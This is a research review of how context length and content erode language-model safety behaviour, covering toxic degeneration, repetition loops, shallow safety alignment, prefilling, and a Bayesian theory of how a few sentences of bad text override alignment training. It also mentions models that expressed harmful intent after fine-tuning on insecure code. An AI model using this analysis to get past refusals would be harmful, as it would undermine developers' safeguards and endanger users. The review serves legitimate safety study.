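# How prompt length and preceding context change whether a language model degenerates

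## What degeneration means, and how earlier text shapes what a model writes next

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which carry out long tasks by operating other software. Developers train the models to decline some requests, but whether a model declines depends partly on the text before the request. The same model may refuse a request in a fresh chat but comply with it after a long conversation.

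OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the pattern in ChatGPT. When someone first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that goes against OpenAI's safeguards. The growing conversation is enough to cause this without any change to the model. Researchers want to know whether the earlier text has this effect because of its length, its content or something else.

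### Next-token prediction and the context

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, a plain-language guide for researchers, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

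$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and the bar means "given". Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, so a response that opens with "Sure" is likely to continue differently from one that opens with "Sorry", even if the two openings were almost equally probable. Because tokens are drawn at random, a single refusal is weak evidence of how the model usually responds. Researchers usually give a model many harmful test requests and report the harmful-response rate, the share that it answers harmfully.

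Everything to the right of the bar is the context: the developer's instructions, any documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the model's own output so far. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. OpenAI's GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Barolo gives a figure of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Many of the long contexts that researchers now study would not have fitted into GPT-3's window.

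A language model receives a chat as one continuous text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that the input is a dialogue with labelled turns, and the model generates a continuation of the assistant's turn. The finished answer then stays in the text that precedes the user's next message. Agents also depend on earlier text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that separate calls to a model can share information only if earlier results go into the next prompt. So a model's mistakes, concessions and changes of tone become part of the text from which it predicts its next words.

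The part of the network that brings earlier text to bear on the next token is attention. For every token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query (what to look for), a key (what the token offers) and a value (the information itself). It compares the current token's query with the key of each token up to that point, and a closer match puts more weight on the matching token's value. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, set out the rule in matrix form. For a single pair of tokens, $i$ and an earlier $j$, it comes to

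$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\beta)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\beta)}$$

where $q$ is a query, $k$ a key and $\beta$ a constant that sets the scale. The weights sum to one, so any text that enters the context competes with the text already there. This does not mean that old text must fade. The exponential magnifies differences, and a token that matches much better than the rest can keep most of the weight even in a long context. The network repeats the whole operation many times over, in parallel and in successive layers.

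Attention allows a model to pick up a task from its context, which Brown and colleagues called in-context learning. In their zero-shot setting, the model receives only an instruction. One-shot adds one worked example, or shot, and few-shot adds as many as will fit in the context, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. For example, given several English sentences with their French translations and then an English sentence alone, the model supplies the French. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training data. Nothing in the procedure restricts the model to useful patterns, so a context full of rude answers also serves as a set of worked examples.

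### Base models and aligned models

A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection of web pages, books and code. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model that receives a question may answer it, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

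Their remedy, which they applied to GPT-3, has two main parts. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample requests and the developer trains the model to predict those responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors for this work and used about 13,000 prompts. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several outputs for the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores. Developers have since added other training materials. For example, Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, a written statement of principles from January 2026.

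The result is an aligned model, which has been trained further to be helpful and to decline harmful requests. A response that declines is called a refusal. Refusals tend to be formulaic, and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) lists "I cannot", "I apologize" and "I am unable" among the usual openings. A model can also respond safely without refusing outright. The "safe completions" method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 trains the model to give a partial or high-level answer where full detail could be unsafe. A test that only searches for a refusal phrase would misjudge some of these answers.

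An aligned model still predicts the next token. Marks and colleagues argue that training after pretraining mostly refines one character, the Assistant, of the many a base model can simulate, though they are unsure how complete this account is. If they are right, a long run of bad answers in the assistant's turns would make a different sort of character a better prediction than the Assistant.

### The senses of "degeneration"

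Holtzman and colleagues used "degeneration" for output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe text from images, still uses the word for the endless repetition of one token or phrase. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used "toxic degeneration" for a different problem, in which base models produce racist, sexist or otherwise toxic language, sometimes from prompts that seem harmless.

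Aligned models can fail in ways that neither usage covers. They may comply with a harmful request they would normally refuse. They may also lose track of their instructions, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports for long autonomous runs. In its widest sense, then, degeneration is any shift in a model's output towards text that its makers or users do not want, whether repetitive, toxic, harmful or contrary to instructions.

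These failures can occur together. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a February 2023 post on the first week of the company's search chatbot, mentions both repetition and responses out of line with the "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. But sharing a name doesn't show that the failures have the same cause. A base model that continues a hateful passage with more hateful text is predicting well, since such passages usually continue that way, whereas an aligned model that does so has failed at something its developers trained it to do.

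Some changes with context are desirable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains why: a request that looks ordinary alone may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, and the model should then respond more cautiously. A model that ignored earlier messages would be unsafe in such cases.

### KL divergence

Several arguments about safety training turn on how much it changed a model's predictions at each point in a response. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens,

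$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$. The result is zero when the distributions are the same. It grows when $Q$ gives little probability to tokens that $P$ favours.

Take a vocabulary of just two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure", with invented numbers. At the start of a response to a harmful request, the aligned model ($P$) gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model ($Q$) gives 0.2 and 0.8. Then

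$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx1.354-0.208=1.146$$

Suppose that later in the response the aligned model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the base model gives each 0.5. The divergence there is about 0.020, less than a fiftieth of the value at the start. The divergence also depends on the order of the two models, so exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes the value at the start to 1.363.

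Qi and colleagues calculate the divergence at each token position in a harmful answer, giving the aligned model and its base model the same request and the same preceding tokens of the answer. A value near zero at position 50 therefore means that, after 49 tokens of harmful answer, the aligned model predicts the next token much as the base model would.

The divergence between two models reflects every difference between them, including tone and formatting that have nothing to do with safety. Small divergences can also add up to a large difference in behavior. If the aligned model has a 2% chance of breaking off a harmful answer at each late position, and the base model has a 0.1% chance, the divergence is only about 0.04 per position, which would look small on a graph. Over 100 positions, however, the aligned model would have about an 87% chance of breaking off, and the base model about a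 10% chance.

### Four things that can vary

The text before a response can vary in its length, its content, the position of the request and its apparent author. The apparent author depends on labels in the dialogue, which mark some text as the user's, some as a document and some as the model's own. Researchers can write text into the model's own turn. Prefilling means writing the first tokens of a response so that the model must continue from them. Marks and colleagues prefilled the opening of a piece of reasoning by Claude Opus 4.

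An experiment that changes two of these things at once cannot separate their effects. Suppose a model refuses a request sent by itself, but complies when the request follows 100 example exchanges, 20,000 tokens in all, in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The context is now longer and full of harmful content, and half of that content is in turns labeled as the model's own. Any of these changes, or some combination of them, could explain the compliance.

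Researchers can separate the effects of length, content and apparent author by comparing contexts that differ in one respect. If 20,000 tokens of recipes produce the same compliance as the harmful exchanges, length alone is enough. If the model still refuses after the recipes, the researcher can quote the harmful exchanges inside the user's message, which changes their apparent author but keeps the wording and very nearly the length. Length may also matter only when the content is harmful. Testing for that requires four contexts: short and harmless, short and harmful, long and harmless, and long and harmful.

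The effect of a request's position is harder to isolate, because filler placed before the request also lengthens the context. A researcher can hold the total length constant and move the request from the beginning to the end, but this brings the request closer to the response, which may also have an effect. In an ordinary long conversation, everything changes at once with each turn, so records of such conversations can show that a model degenerates but don't reliably show why.

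### The question of the first tokens

Qi and colleagues propose that safety training changes a model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a response, which they call shallow safety alignment. This would give many of these effects a common explanation. On this account, a refusal holds because the response opens with something like "I cannot", and earlier text prevents the refusal by making another opening more likely. The main question is whether safe behaviour depends mostly on those first tokens or also on something that operates throughout the response.

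If the account is right, the KL divergence between an aligned model and its base model should be large at the start of a response and small afterwards. Prefilling the opening should largely determine whether the model refuses, so a base model that starts with a refusal should keep refusing, and an aligned model that starts by agreeing should keep complying. Long contexts that weaken refusals should also have little further effect once researchers hold the opening fixed.

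That last prediction is probably the most informative, because a large divergence at the first token might show only where a refusal becomes visible. The network's internal state could already favour refusal before the response begins, in which case the words "I cannot" would reflect the refusal rather than cause it. Holding the opening constant while varying the context avoids this problem.

It would count against the account if aligned models began harmful answers and then stopped on their own often enough to matter, or if a long context changed the middle of a response while leaving the opening the same. Some failures also have no refusal to displace, since an agent that drops an instruction three hours into a task may never have faced a request it should have refused. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer complicate the account further, because their first tokens belong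 to the reasoning and the answer may not begin until thousands of tokens later.

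## Measurements on models without safety training

A base model has not learned to refuse, so its response to earlier text reflects next-token prediction alone. Researchers have mainly measured how earlier text affects two kinds of degeneration, toxic language and repetition. Much of this work dates from 2020 to 2023, and the exact rates it reports were measured on models that few people still use.

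### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues drew their prompts from the OpenWebText Corpus, a collection of about 8 million English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They split the pages into sentences and scored each one with Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates the probability that people would find a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make them leave a discussion. Only about 2% of the pages scored 0.5 or higher, so a random sample would have contained little toxic text. To include more, they took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They then cut each sentence in two and used the first half as the prompt, which left the second half as the human writer's continuation.

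After filtering, about 99,000 prompts remained, with an average length of 11.7 tokens. About 22,000 scored 0.5 or higher and counted as toxic, and the other 77,000 counted as harmless. The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL, one set to write web text and the other to write in the style of Wikipedia. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, of up to 20 tokens each. At each step, the software sampled the next token from the smallest set of tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

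At least one of the 25 continuations was toxic for 82% to 90% of toxic prompts, depending on the model, and for 44% to 60% of harmless prompts. These shares are high partly because each model continued every prompt 25 times. If each continuation had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, 48% of prompts would produce at least one toxic continuation.

The models could also produce toxic text without a prompt. When GPT-2 was given only the marker that starts a text, about 33% of sets of 25 passages contained at least one toxic passage, compared with 48% after harmless prompts. How the sentences were selected probably explains some of that rise. About half of the full sentences were toxic, but only 22,000 of the first halves used as prompts were, so at least 27,000 of the harmless prompts must be the openings of toxic sentences, and some of these make a toxic ending likely. Among the prompts that led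 every model to write highly toxic text, the innocent-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of".

Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents, taken from either the least toxic or the most toxic 2% of the corpus. The table gives the chance that at least one of 25 generated texts is toxic.

| Model | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
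|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-2 after training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| GPT-2 after training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

Training on clean text cut the toxicity rate by nearly three quarters without a prompt, but by only a third after toxic prompts. Part of that gap comes from the measure, which compresses differences near 100%. If every continuation is assumed to have the same chance of being toxic, the cuts in that chance are about 76% and 57%, so clean training still reduced toxicity less after toxic prompts. Context could also reduce toxicity, as the model trained on toxic text was toxic less often after a harmless prompt than with no prompt.

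### How closely continuations follow the prompt

In the source documents, the toxicity of the two halves had a correlation of −0.08, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A model that reproduced this pattern would write slightly milder text after more toxic prompts, but models write more toxic text after them. In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave 10,000 of the prompts to a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters and sampled 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each. The toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts, whereas the toxicity of the human continuations fell slightly as the prompts became more toxic. Du and colleagues link this result to the fact that large models sometimes repeat phrases from their prompts.

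Other base models behaved similarly. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that more toxic prompts led to more toxic continuations in both GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model, and GPT-3. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that larger Gopher models from DeepMind matched the prompt's toxicity more closely, up to about 7 billion parameters. Toxicity without a prompt was low and did not increase with model size. The larger models seem to have become better at continuing whatever they received, without becoming more toxic in general.

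The correlation of −0.08 in human text can't show that models follow their context more than people do, because sentences were selected for the dataset by the toxicity score of the whole sentence. If a highly toxic sentence has a mild first half, its second half must be toxic, while a sentence with a toxic first half can reach the same score with a mild ending. This pushes the correlation down, and Du and colleagues give the sampling as the reason human continuations score so high after mild prompts. In web text not selected this way, toxic openings probably do tend to have toxic endings. The rise in the models' own curves doesn't depend on the comparison with human writers.

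### Longer prompts

Tests with prompts of a dozen tokens reveal little about the effect of long contexts. In *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) cut whole web documents, rather than single sentences, in half to make prompts that averaged about 400 tokens. Their dataset has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, and they tested 62 models on a sample of it, with ten continuations per prompt. Among base models, the correlation between prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity was 0.65.

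Multilingual models also produced more toxic text from these prompts than from a translated version of RealToxicityPrompts. Jain and colleagues think the longer prompts are a likely reason, but they did not test this, and the two sets also differ in their source texts and selection methods. Length and content also change together, because a longer passage from a hostile web page contains more hostility and gives the model more evidence of what kind of page it is continuing.

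Few studies seem to vary a prompt's length while holding its toxicity fixed, and none of the work above does. One could cut the same documents after 10, 50 and 200 tokens, keep those whose toxicity score is the same at every cut, and compare the continuations. This would require a score that means the same thing at every length, which Perspective API may not provide.

### Toxicity scores and the length of a text

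*GLM-130B* reports that the score seemed to rise with sentence length, and therefore scores only the first complete sentence of each continuation. By contrast, *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data* (2022) reports that for short continuations from GPT-2-type models, the average score fell as the text got longer.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) varied the length of answers requested from the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, using 20 requests for insults. With no length specified, the answers averaged 20 words and had a mean toxicity score of 0.478. When the request asked for 100 words, the answers averaged 74 words and scored 0.463, and when it asked for 500, they averaged 528 words and scored 0.382. The researchers then pasted 25 copies of each short answer together to match the length of the long ones. The scores rose slightly,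 which suggests that length alone did not cause the lower scores. More likely, the long answers scored lower because they surrounded their insults with more harmless text.

The findings need not conflict. Depending on the text, a longer passage can score higher because it has more room for an offensive sentence, or lower because it has more room for harmless material. Scoring passages of equal length would help. The first-sentence rule in *GLM-130B* comes close to that but misses any degeneration that starts later. Rates from different studies are also hard to compare because Gehman and colleagues stopped each continuation at 20 tokens, Du and colleagues at 100, and Jain and colleagues at 512.

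Perspective API has other weaknesses for this purpose. *Recourse for reclamation* (2024) points out that its makers meant it to help people moderate human comments, and that its use on model output came later. Gehman and colleagues compared its labels with their own on 100 human-written texts and 100 GPT-2 texts, and found 88% agreement on the human texts but 80% on GPT-2's. They also found that scores rose with the likelihood that a text was in African American English, a known bias of such tools. The tool also changes over time, a problem that *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examines, and Jain and colleagues advise researchers to rerun evaluations rather than copy scores from earlier papers.

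### Repetition that reinforces itself

Repetition is easier to measure, since a researcher can read the probability of a repeated sentence directly from the model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, did this with a model of 750 million parameters that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They placed copies of one sentence in the context, up to 100 of them, and recorded how probable the model made the next copy. For a sentence $s$ of $L$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_L$, the average token probability after $n$ copies is

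$$\mathrm{TP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}P(x_l\mid \underbrace{s,\dots,s}_{n\ \text{copies}},\,x_1,\dots,x_{l-1})$$

The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. Even the random strings showed the effect, though the probability of sentences that were more probable to begin with rose faster and soon levelled off at a high value.

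This explains how a loop can sustain itself. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produces sentences with a high initial probability, and these reinforce fastest. Once the model writes one of them twice, a third copy becomes more likely, and so on. In the human-written Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

Each copy in this experiment also makes the context longer, but length is an unlikely cause, because adding unrelated text would not make a model more likely to predict one particular string of random words. The number of copies matters, much as the number of bad examples does in later experiments on aligned models.

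### Where the loops come from

Li and colleagues think self-reinforcement is a by-product of something simpler, the repetition in the training data. They sorted several text collections by how repetitive the documents were, divided each into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on every part. Their measure, rep-2, is the share of two-word sequences in a text that duplicate an earlier one:

$$\text{rep-2}=1-\frac{\text{number of distinct two-word sequences}}{\text{number of two-word sequences}}$$

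Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they exaggerated the repetition by more than ten times.

Repetitive documents differ from others in many ways, so correlation alone would leave room for other causes. Li and colleagues therefore kept the Wikipedia data the same and randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training. Under greedy decoding, rep-2 fell from 47% to 10%, against about 4% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 38%. Hiding repeated phrases also made the model worse at predicting real text, where some repetition is useful because, for example, a name that has appeared once in an article will often appear again.

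The data also mattered more than the style of training. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, had a rep-2 of 48% before further training and 15% after training on instructions and answers with little repetition. Training it instead on instruction data built from Wikipedia articles, which repeat more, raised the figure to 54%.

The two explanations are more compatible than this dispute suggests, because Xu and colleagues describe what happens as a text grows, while Li and colleagues describe why a model would have learned to behave that way. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, connected the two in a small artificial task where a network had to find its way through a graph and could return to the start at any point. When 0.1% of the training examples were endless loops, the probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued,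 but it stayed roughly constant without those examples.

The network in that task still looped without them, so a loop can begin without self-reinforcement. Pipis and colleagues trace the start of some loops to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the training data take the correct step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time, but the model cannot tell the correct step from four others. It will spread the 70% evenly over all five, so each gets 14%, less than the 30% for returning to the start. Under greedy decoding, the model will then return to the start every time.

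### Loops in recent models

Larger models and better training data made loops less common, but loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. These are not base models, but they fail in the same way. Pipis and colleagues gave several open models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. More random sampling largely removed the loops, but the weaker models still wrote longer answers than necessary.

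In one case the researchers stopped a small model just before its final loop and had its larger teacher model continue from the same text, which it did without getting stuck. A single case proves little, but it shows that one model can loop in a context where another does not, so the context is not the whole cause. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it covers, both open and closed, and links loops of numbers to tasks whose long outputs fill the context.

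Loops also make models more expensive to run. *DharmaOCR* tested document-reading models on 496 pages of Brazilian Portuguese and counted a failure when a model hit its output limit and had repeated stretches of text. Among the models it went on to train, the failure rate before that training ranged from 0.6% to 34%. A looping request runs until it hits the limit and takes up memory that other requests need, so a single one could in some cases nearly double the computing time and cost of a whole batch. Training the models to prefer normal transcriptions over looping ones cut the failure rate by up to 88%. Agents can get stuck in a similar way when they repeat the same action.

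### From base models to aligned models

The link between prompt and continuation is weaker but still present in models with further training. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 in base models, 0.44 in models trained to follow instructions, and 0.49 in those also trained on preferences. The three groups contain different models, so training may not account for all of the difference. In the preference-trained group, the correlation was 0.43 for prompts of low toxicity and 0.16 for highly toxic ones, which would fit a model that has learned not to follow hostile text. However, correlations shrink when they are calculated over only part of a range, and Jain and colleagues give no matching figures for base models.

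Sentence completion is also an odd test for a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues instead looked at GPT-4's answers to 52,002 requests of the kind that users make. The answers had an average toxicity of only 0.027, and their toxicity had a correlation of 0.34 with that of the requests. Some of this correlation is appropriate, because a faithful translation of an insult should also be insulting.

A low toxicity score is not evidence of safety either, because polite, accurate instructions for something dangerous would score as harmless. An aligned model could therefore go from refusing such requests to answering them with no visible change in toxicity, so researchers studying refusals have to judge what the answers contain.

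A base model also can't show how firmly a refusal holds, because it hasn't been trained to refuse. But if safety alignment is shallow, its curves should help predict what an aligned model does after the first few tokens. The aligned model should then follow its context much as its base model would, with toxic text leading to more toxic text.

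## Mathematical accounts of how context shifts behaviour

If an aligned model still follows its context much as a base model would, it should be possible to calculate how much bad text it takes to undo its training. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) attempts this with a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. The framework treats a model as a blend of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved, and treats the context as evidence about which source is producing the text.

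Nardo (2023) had already described the idea less formally in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which treats a chatbot as a superposition of friendly and hostile characters whose weights change as the text goes on. Marks and colleagues now hold a related view, that training refines one character among many. Part of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if a model is predicting a character, since someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways.

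### A mixture of two behaviours

The framework gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour in a given context is the average score of the next sentence it would write. Wolf and colleagues then split the probability that the model gives to a whole text $s$, before any prompt, into two parts:

$$P(s)=\alpha P_-(s)+(1-\alpha)P_+(s)$$

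Here $P_-$ is the bad part, $P_+$ the good part, and $\alpha$ the bad part's share. The split itself assumes very little, because anyone can divide a distribution in two, for example by sorting the sources of the training text into two groups. The substantial assumptions concern the bad part. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$, whatever text comes first. It must also stay distinguishable from the good part, so that after any amount of bad text the next sentence still separates the two by more than $\beta$ on average:

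$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_-}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_-(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P_+(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]>\beta$$

This is the KL divergence again, computed over whole sentences instead of tokens. If $\beta$ is 6, a typical sentence from the bad part is at least 400 times more probable under the bad part than under the good part.

After the model reads a context $s$, it is still a mixture of the same two parts, but with different weights. The rule of conditional probability gives the new weight $w$ of the bad part:

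$$\ln\frac{w}{1-w}=\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\ln\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the bad part. The first term on the right is its starting value and the second is the evidence from the context. Each sentence of bad text adds more than $\beta$ to the evidence on average, so the evidence grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The table follows a model in which $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 18 and each bad sentence adds exactly 6.

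| Bad sentences in the context | Log-odds of the bad part | Weight of the bad part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18 | 0.0000015% |
| 1 | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 2 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | +6 | 99.75% |

The first two sentences shift the log-odds as much as the next two, but they have almost no visible effect. A tester who stopped after two sentences would probably conclude that the model was robust.

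### How much bad text is enough

Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. For any small number $\varepsilon$, there is a text of

$$n=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences after which the model's average score is below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. The proof begins by adding up the divergences, sentence by sentence. Texts of $n$ sentences from the bad part favour it by more than $\beta n$ on average, and at least one text must do as well as the average. Wolf and colleagues then show that the gap between the whole model's score and the bad part's score is at most

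$$2\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$$

and they choose $n$ large enough to push this below $\varepsilon$.

With $\ln(1/\alpha)=18$, $\beta=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives $(18+2.30+1.39)/6$, or about 3.6 sentences. Doubling $\ln(1/\alpha)$ to 36 gives about 6.6, so training that made the bad behaviour about 65 million times rarer would add only three sentences. If the developer filters the output by generating 1,000 responses each time and keeping the best, the guaranteed length grows by $\ln(1000)/\beta$, or a little over one sentence.

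These lengths are upper limits, so a shorter text might be enough. The theorem does not show how common such texts are. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long samples from the bad part have the same effect, assuming a limit on how much the evidence varies from text to text.

### Protective instructions and good replies

Developers often place instructions about good behaviour ahead of the user's text. In the framework, these instructions are evidence for the good part, and later bad text has to outweigh them. The length of bad text that guarantees misbehaviour grows linearly with the length of the instructions, plus a smaller term that grows with the square root of that length. In the linear term, each sentence of instructions adds $\beta'/\beta$ sentences, where $\beta'$ is an upper limit on how strongly a good sentence favours the good part on average. In one test, Wolf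 and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 20, $\beta'$ at 30 and the variance of the evidence at 50 per sentence. With those values and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, ten sentences of instructions raise the required length by about 20 sentences.

In a conversation, the model's own replies have a similar effect. An aligned model's early replies most likely come from the good part, and each one becomes part of the context. A refusal therefore makes the next refusal more likely, and the user has to supply enough bad text to offset both the model's earlier replies and its initial tendency toward the good part. If the user's messages are too short to do this, the model can keep refusing indefinitely.

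This contradicts an argument in Nardo's post that chatbots will tend to end up as their hostile characters. Nardo reasoned that a single rude reply permanently rules out a friendly character, while no amount of politeness rules out a hostile one, since it can be polite for a while. Readers responded with an example in which a friendly character always writes A, a hostile one writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a 50% share. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the friendly character, so after ten of them the odds are 1,024 to 1. The overall chance that a B ever appears levels off at 50%. Nardo conceded that the argument had been "sloppy".

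Some readers defended a weaker version because a finite context window discards old evidence, so the hostile character's share never reaches zero. But in the example, even with a window of only 100 lines, the chance of a B at each step would be about 4 in $10^{31}$. Discarding old lines would matter only if each line carried very little evidence.

### The test on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so they used the unchanged chat model as the good part and a copy fine-tuned on statements that express one undesirable trait, such as disagreeableness or hostility to immigration, as the bad part.

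They sampled text from the bad stand-in and gave it to both models. In the test for agreeableness, the divergence between the two stayed above about 20 per sentence, as the theory requires. In a second experiment, they measured how closely the chat model matched the bad stand-in as both read more of this text. The divergence fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences and then approached zero. In the linear fit, $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$, the point where the two parts have equal weight, was three sentences, and the chat model's answers turned bad at about that length. A protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their tests, Wolf and colleagues give possible values of 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$, which would put the point of equal weight between one and six sentences.

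The two experiments are not fully consistent, because the same chat model represents the good part in the first and the whole mixture in the second. The good part should stay distinct from the bad part however long the text becomes, whereas the whole mixture should converge on the bad part. The result also has a simpler explanation, since a model that tends to continue in the style of its context would converge in much the same way. The test therefore confirms that a few sentences can be enough, but it is weak evidence that the model contains two separate parts. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct support. It found that two clusters described the internal states of a text-and-image model better than one, three or four did, though the different contexts given to the model may have produced that grouping.

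Surprisingly, the estimated $\beta$ was only a fifth as large when Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, which would make it easier to bring out. In a hypothetical case where training raised $\ln(1/\alpha)$ from 6 to 18 and $\beta$ from 1.2 to 6, the point of equal weight would fall from five sentences to three.

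### A Bayesian law for examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, apply the same reasoning to worked examples. Updating the weights of several hypotheses as evidence comes in is called Bayesian inference. If a model does this over the tasks it learned in training, the probability it gives to the next example after $n$ shots should be

$$p_n=\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

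where $\rho^+$ is the prior, the weight that the model gives to the demonstrated task before any examples, and $\rho^-$ is the weight of everything else. $P^+$ is the probability of an example if the demonstrated task is the right one, and $P^-$ its probability otherwise. The efficiency $K$ sets how much each example counts, since a long example may carry more evidence than a short one.

The formula is a weighted average of $P^+$ and $P^-$, and the log-odds of the weights are

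$$\ln\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}+Kn\ln\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

This has the same form as the rule in Wolf and colleagues' framework, with $K\ln(P^+/P^-)$ in place of $\beta$. Suppose the demonstrated task is a harmful behaviour, with $\rho^+=0.001$, $P^+=0.5$, $P^-=0.1$ and $K=1$. The two weights are equal after about 4.3 examples. If training cuts $\rho^+$ to one in a million, this takes about 8.6 examples. In both cases $p_n$ eventually rises to $P^+=0.5$, so a lower prior delays the behaviour, but only a lower $P^+$ reduces its final probability.

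Arora and colleagues first checked the law on small GPT-2-type models trained on artificial text from five known random processes. All five were equally common in the data, and the priors recovered from the fitted curves were also roughly equal. They then trained the models further on only one of the five. A little of this training greatly changed the priors but left the models' knowledge of the other four processes mostly intact, so examples in the prompt could still bring those patterns back. With more training that knowledge faded too, though larger models needed more training before the patterns stopped returning. A second method, which trains a model to prefer one output over another, disturbed its knowledge more widely and made every formula fit worse.

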